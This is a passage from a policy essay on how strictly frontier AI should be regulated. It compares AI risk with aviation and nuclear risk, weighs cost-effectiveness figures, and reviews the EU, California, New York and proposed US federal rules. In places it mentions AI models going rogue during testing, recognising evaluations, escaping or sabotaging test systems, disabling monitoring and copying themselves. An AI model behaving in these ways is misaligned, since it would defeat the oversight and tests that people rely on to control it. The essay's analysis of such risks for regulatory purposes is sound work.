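The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio depends heavily on what is being compared. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted 387 deaths on scheduled flights in 2025, and using that figure instead of 150 lowers the ratio to about 1,500. More importantly, both totals cover the whole world, and many people never fly. The superforecasters' figures imply a yearly risk of about 74 in a million for each person. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 0.27 in a million per year for someone who takes eight flights. For that passenger, AI is about 280 times as dangerous as flying, or about 74 times at IATA's higher figure of 1 in 8 million per flight. It would take a much lower forecast to close that gap. The image of daily crashes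 is also misleading because the forecasters expect no such deaths in most years and a small chance of an enormous number in one.

The answers about delay are harder to interpret because respondents who chose a 50-year delay gave up nothing and did not have to picture a relative dying of a disease that AI might have cured. They also had to take the 5% risk as given, whereas in a separate October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, 75% of Australians said that AI does not present a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. Forced choices can also make opinion look more one-sided. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with the 72% who put risk management first when the Queensland researchers offered only two options.

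Half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk. A selfish person with 40 years left to live would gain by accepting a risk of up to one in three in return for 20 more years. Some respondents may have doubted that the benefits would come, or paid little attention to the numbers. Others may have felt that a chance of mass death differs in kind from the same risk to themselves, or that nobody is entitled to take such a chance with other people's lives. Standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out both of these concerns. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Australians want caution and distrust AI companies, but weak evidence of how many years of progress they would really give up.

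### Whether existing practice is a sound model

The argument from other industries depends on governments already handling risk sensibly. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates of what 587 American measures cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000 in 1993 prices. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

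Costs varied as widely between regulators. The median was $23,000 for measures associated with the Federal Aviation Administration and $7.6 million for those associated with the Environmental Protection Agency. Aviation is known for strict regulation, yet its median cost was about one three-hundredth of the EPA's.

Applied to AI, these precedents would justify very different amounts of spending. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, or about 13.6 million years of life if each person had 40 years left. After adjusting for prices, which have a little more than doubled since 1993, the median cost of preventing injuries would justify spending about $1.4 trillion on that reduction. The median for toxic substances would justify about $84 trillion, nearly three years of US economic output.

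The figures for toxic substances need careful interpretation. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later pointed out that agencies had never adopted many of the most expensive measures in the collection, so their cost does not show what governments were willing to pay. Counting only life-years also leaves out other reasons to control pollution, such as preventing illness and protecting wildlife. But cost-effectiveness still varied widely among the rules that agencies did adopt. Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated that moving money from the least efficient measures to the most efficient could save about 60,000 more American lives a year at no extra cost.

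Existing practice is therefore a poor guide to how much a society should pay for safety. Governments overpay to control some chemicals, and matching the most expensive precedent for AI could waste money that would save more lives in hospitals or on roads. Comparing the cost per year of life saved can also favour AI rules. If $10 billion of testing and research lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would cost about $74,000 per year of American life saved, less than the median measure in the 1995 collection after inflation. A rule that cost $1 trillion would have to lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 to be equally good value.

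## What strict regulation would require of AI developers, and what the law requires now

Whether strict regulation is worthwhile depends on what it makes developers do, and other industries show what "strict" can mean. Özcan found that in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable after weighing it against the technology's benefits. Companies in these industries test for conditions defined in advance and often have to take a specific action if the risk is too high. Inspectors check at the start and keep checking afterwards. AI developers, by contrast, mostly watch for loosely defined warning signs and may respond in loosely defined ways.

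Strict regulation in this sense combines approval before use, proof of safety by the developer, independent inspection, incident reporting and the power to stop operation. Nuclear reactor regulation comes closest to having all five. Federal agencies judge the safety of their own dams, and a drug company has to show only that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

### The five controls applied to a frontier model

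A developer trains a frontier model, then usually lets its own staff and software use it before releasing it to customers. Each control could apply at any of these stages.

| Control | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permission to start a training run above a set size | Permission to give the model real work inside the company | Permission to offer it for stated uses |
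| Proof of safety | A forecast of the model's abilities and a security plan | Evidence that the model cannot escape or sabotage its test systems | A safety case for public use |
| Inspection | Checks on computing power and security | Access to the unreleased model and its activity logs | Outside tests, repeated after updates |
| Incident reporting | Theft of the model, unexpected abilities | Escape attempts, disabled monitoring | Harm to the public, serious misuse |
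| Power to stop | Pause the run | Shut the model off inside the company | Withdraw it from customers |

Release is the easiest stage to regulate, but the danger can start earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI failed that year to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. A rule requiring approval only before release would not have covered that test. Before training, a regulator has no model to examine and must rely on the developer's forecast. Requiring approval before wide internal use would probably add the most to a release rule, because the model exists by then and outsiders can test it before it gets access to the company's systems.

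A model becomes harder to stop once copies leave the developer's computers. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and nobody can recall them. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that every published copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. He also pointed out that users can easily remove the safeguards from such models. They could presumably remove the shutdown code too, unless the computer chips enforced it.

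Inspection is hard because few outsiders have the skills, computing power and access it needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Assessors who see only a model's answers also miss risks they might find with access to its inner workings, but developers worry deeper access could expose their secrets. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a regulator's list that rotates auditors between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The NRC avoids much of this problem by keeping its own inspectors at each plant.

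In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, called for AI labs to adopt the working habits of the nuclear industry. He had also overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's safety framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). Robinson resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable systems. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his demand for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake cannot become a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could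 safely manage.

Robinson also warned that models are getting better at recognising tests, which would weaken any layers of protection that rely on them.

### Letting a risk limit inform decisions

Proof of safety requires a standard, and Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used in training. Regulators can measure this early, but it predicts danger poorly, so they should use it only to select models for closer examination. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Tests can show fairly well whether a model has crossed it, but the danger also depends on who wants to misuse that ability and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold limits the estimated risk itself. It is the ideal standard in principle, but nobody can yet make the estimates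 reliably.

They would therefore use a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, starting with a chain of events that leads from an ability to a harm. As an invented example, suppose a regulator will let a model add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. Then

10 × (increase in each group's chance of success) ≤ 1/10,000,

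so the model may raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop nine groups out of ten from getting help, the permitted increase rises to 1 in 10,000. The developer would work out which ability gives that much help, and set one capability threshold for a model without safeguards and a higher one for a model with them.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues do not want the decision to rest on the number alone. If 100 groups would try instead of ten, the help a model may give falls tenfold. Intelligence agencies know more about such groups, while developers know more about the model, so neither can do the calculation well alone. A strict cut-off would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. To make that harder, a regulator could have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, without asking any of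 them to estimate the overall risk.

A limit can influence a decision without determining it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to run further tests with outsiders, or notify its board or the regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The NRC uses its safety goals similarly.

A company that states in advance how much risk it will accept cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common scale also lets a regulator compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, the proposal by Koessler and colleagues leaves much discretion to whoever makes the final decision. It would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too risky if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability brings large benefits. That is reasonable advice for a regulator, but a developer with a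 product to sell will often find such reasons. Koessler and colleagues consider governments the most legitimate bodies to define the limits on risk.

A limit also needs to specify which dangers it covers. American rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million per launch from each of flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. An AI limit that covered only biological attacks should likewise be stricter than one covering every route to catastrophe. The period covered also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months of release would miss a weapon that took terrorists three years to build.

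### Why developers measure added risk

Most safety regulators assess a product's total danger, while AI developers increasingly assess how much danger a new model adds to what already exists. This makes sense for a familiar harm such as cybercrime, because criminals would attack hospitals even without the model, and its developer should answer only for the increase. European transport regulators apply a related principle, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one.

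The trouble is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline itself keeps moving, total risk can climb without any single release looking dangerous, which the paper likens to boiling a frog slowly. Suppose a developer approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from its predecessor. After 20 releases the risk has grown by a factor of

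1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7,

although every release passed. With the first model as a fixed baseline, the second release would already have failed.

Measuring a model's added risk against competitors' models is even worse. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each truthfully report that their own adds almost nothing, because customers could get the same help from the other. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect their rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. They prefer to measure added risk for harms that AI makes worse, but not for harms that AI creates. Loss of control over an AI system is a harm that AI creates. Its probability without AI is zero, so the added risk is the whole risk, and a developer who subtracts a rival's contribution is no longer measuring that risk.

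### Current rules and bills

No jurisdiction in the table below applies all five controls to frontier AI.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Approval before release | Outside checks | Incident reports | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | None, but developers who follow the code send a safety report | External evaluators in specified cases | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission can order restriction or recall |
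| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | None required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | None required | Within 72 hours | None |
| US federal framework | Voluntary since June 2026 | None, but developers can give the government early access | Government tests by agreement | None required | None in the framework itself |
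| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Not among its main duties | Independent audits | Required | Not among its main duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | None | Registered evaluators | Evaluators report imminent dangers within 72 hours | A federal court can block a model |
| Company frameworks | In use | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides |

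None of these appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European rules come closest. The AI Act requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk. Developers who follow the code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, are expected to define how much risk they will accept and leave a safety margin. But Ziosi and colleagues note that a developer may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. A company can therefore comply without saying whether it thinks the chance of disaster is 1% or 1 in a million.

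The European rules are nevertheless the strictest in force. They apply extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Their main gap is developers' internal use of their own models, since most duties concern models offered in Europe.

California's law covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them, so a cautious framework exposes it to more liability than a vague one.

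Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Britain's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but under it, such accidents should happen less than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 sets no limit on frequency. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by the end of 2050, which works out to about 1 in 25 a year, or 200 times the British frequency. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covers the whole world and includes disasters that only cost money, but the gap is far wider than for the British regulator's limit on one person's risk.

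The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The federal framework formally requires little of AI developers, but officials have other powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. If so, it lacks most of the features that make licensing work elsewhere, such as published criteria that developers can prepare to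 meet.

### The bills before Congress

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of three representatives promoted in July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

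Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

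Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why that power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft would not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on AI that escapes or automates AI research.

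The word "imminent" matters most for the argument from other industries. A 5% chance of catastrophe within a decade is about 1 in 200 a year, and a court would be unlikely to call that imminent. The draft is designed for a model that has already shown a specific danger. It would give regulators no way to act on a persistent low probability, which is the purpose of limits for reactors and dams. The test in the American benzene case, which required only a "significant" risk, would be much easier to meet.

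Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved, since the government had just forced it to withdraw models. But rules that protect a company from arbitrary officials can also protect it from careful ones, and Anthropic's draft bill does little to distinguish between the two. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft.

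Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a federal law could leave the country with weaker rules than it would otherwise have. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and it would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards later. Party politics makes it hard to predict what will pass. According to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, President Trump has called the warnings from AI insiders a "HOAX", and the Republican governors of Florida and Utah are pursuing state rules despite Trump's opposition.

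### What companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risk intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability, and the leading developers mostly did. Koessler and colleagues observed that the companies focused more on whether a capability could cause great harm than on how likely it was to do so.

Companies sometimes act on these frameworks. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. But companies can also rewrite their promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to unilaterally stop training if its safety measures fell behind.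 Such changes are unsurprising in a competitive market, but a legal duty that applies to every developer would remove the excuse of competition within one country.

### When nobody can prove that a model is safe

If a government required developers to show that they met a numerical limit on risk, the limit would work as a ban. Nobody could show with present methods that a frontier model had, for instance, less than a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, so safe models would fail along with dangerous ones.

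Russell's position implies that a ban would be the right outcome for now. In his Senate statement, he calls further progress towards human-level general AI an "unacceptable risk" with current safety methods and understanding, and says developers should have to demonstrate safety "rigorously" before release. The ban would last until they learned how to do so. Russell expects the requirement to speed up that learning, because companies would have to study how to make their systems predictable before selling them.

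Since "safe" is too vague to test, Russell proposes starting with a few red lines. Developers would have to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that crossed a line would be removed from the market immediately. These rules are far more concrete than a probability, but some would ban almost every language model. The defamation rule would remove harmless homework assistants along with dangerous systems, because models sometimes invent false claims about people and no developer can prove that its model never will. The rule against self-copying is better targeted, because fewer models can copy themselves and the harm could be much greater.

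Russell says that regulators already require developers to prove safety in nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Those regulators do require developers to make the case for safety, but they seldom ask for proof in his sense. The FAA accepts software without a calculated failure rate, and the FDA approves drugs that it knows will kill some patients. A regulator could therefore require AI developers to make the case for safety without demanding something impossible.

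Staged requirements are meant to do that by requiring developers to show only what they can at each stage. A compute threshold would determine which models to examine, and each capability threshold a model crossed would trigger particular safeguards. A developer might release a model that passed to a small group of users first, then more widely if nothing went wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk thresholds could also be tiered, as they are under ALARP.

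The main objection to staged rules is that they never establish a model's total risk. ALARP applies only below an upper limit, and a developer could pass every stage with a model whose risk is still above that limit. Staged rules also depend on the tests used to decide whether a model moves to the next stage, and Robinson fears that models are learning to recognise those tests. Still, a regulator who finds a problem at an early stage can stop the process there, which most current laws don't allow.

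In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the search for proof, arguing that safety is mostly not a property of a model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so testing it more thoroughly would not settle whether it is safe. Email filters and bank checks are better placed to catch the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would also limit each AI system's access to what its task requires, and rely on existing regulators for uses in fields such as medicine and transport. In their view, a limit that developers cannot prove they meet would concentrate AI in a few companies without making anyone safer.

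This argument is persuasive for fraud and many other misuses, where the harm passes through an institution that can check it, but less persuasive for the period before release. A medicines regulator can refuse an AI diagnostic tool, but no sector regulator oversees an unreleased model that a developer is using to build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would at least help outsiders learn of problems at that stage, though someone would still need the authority to act on them.
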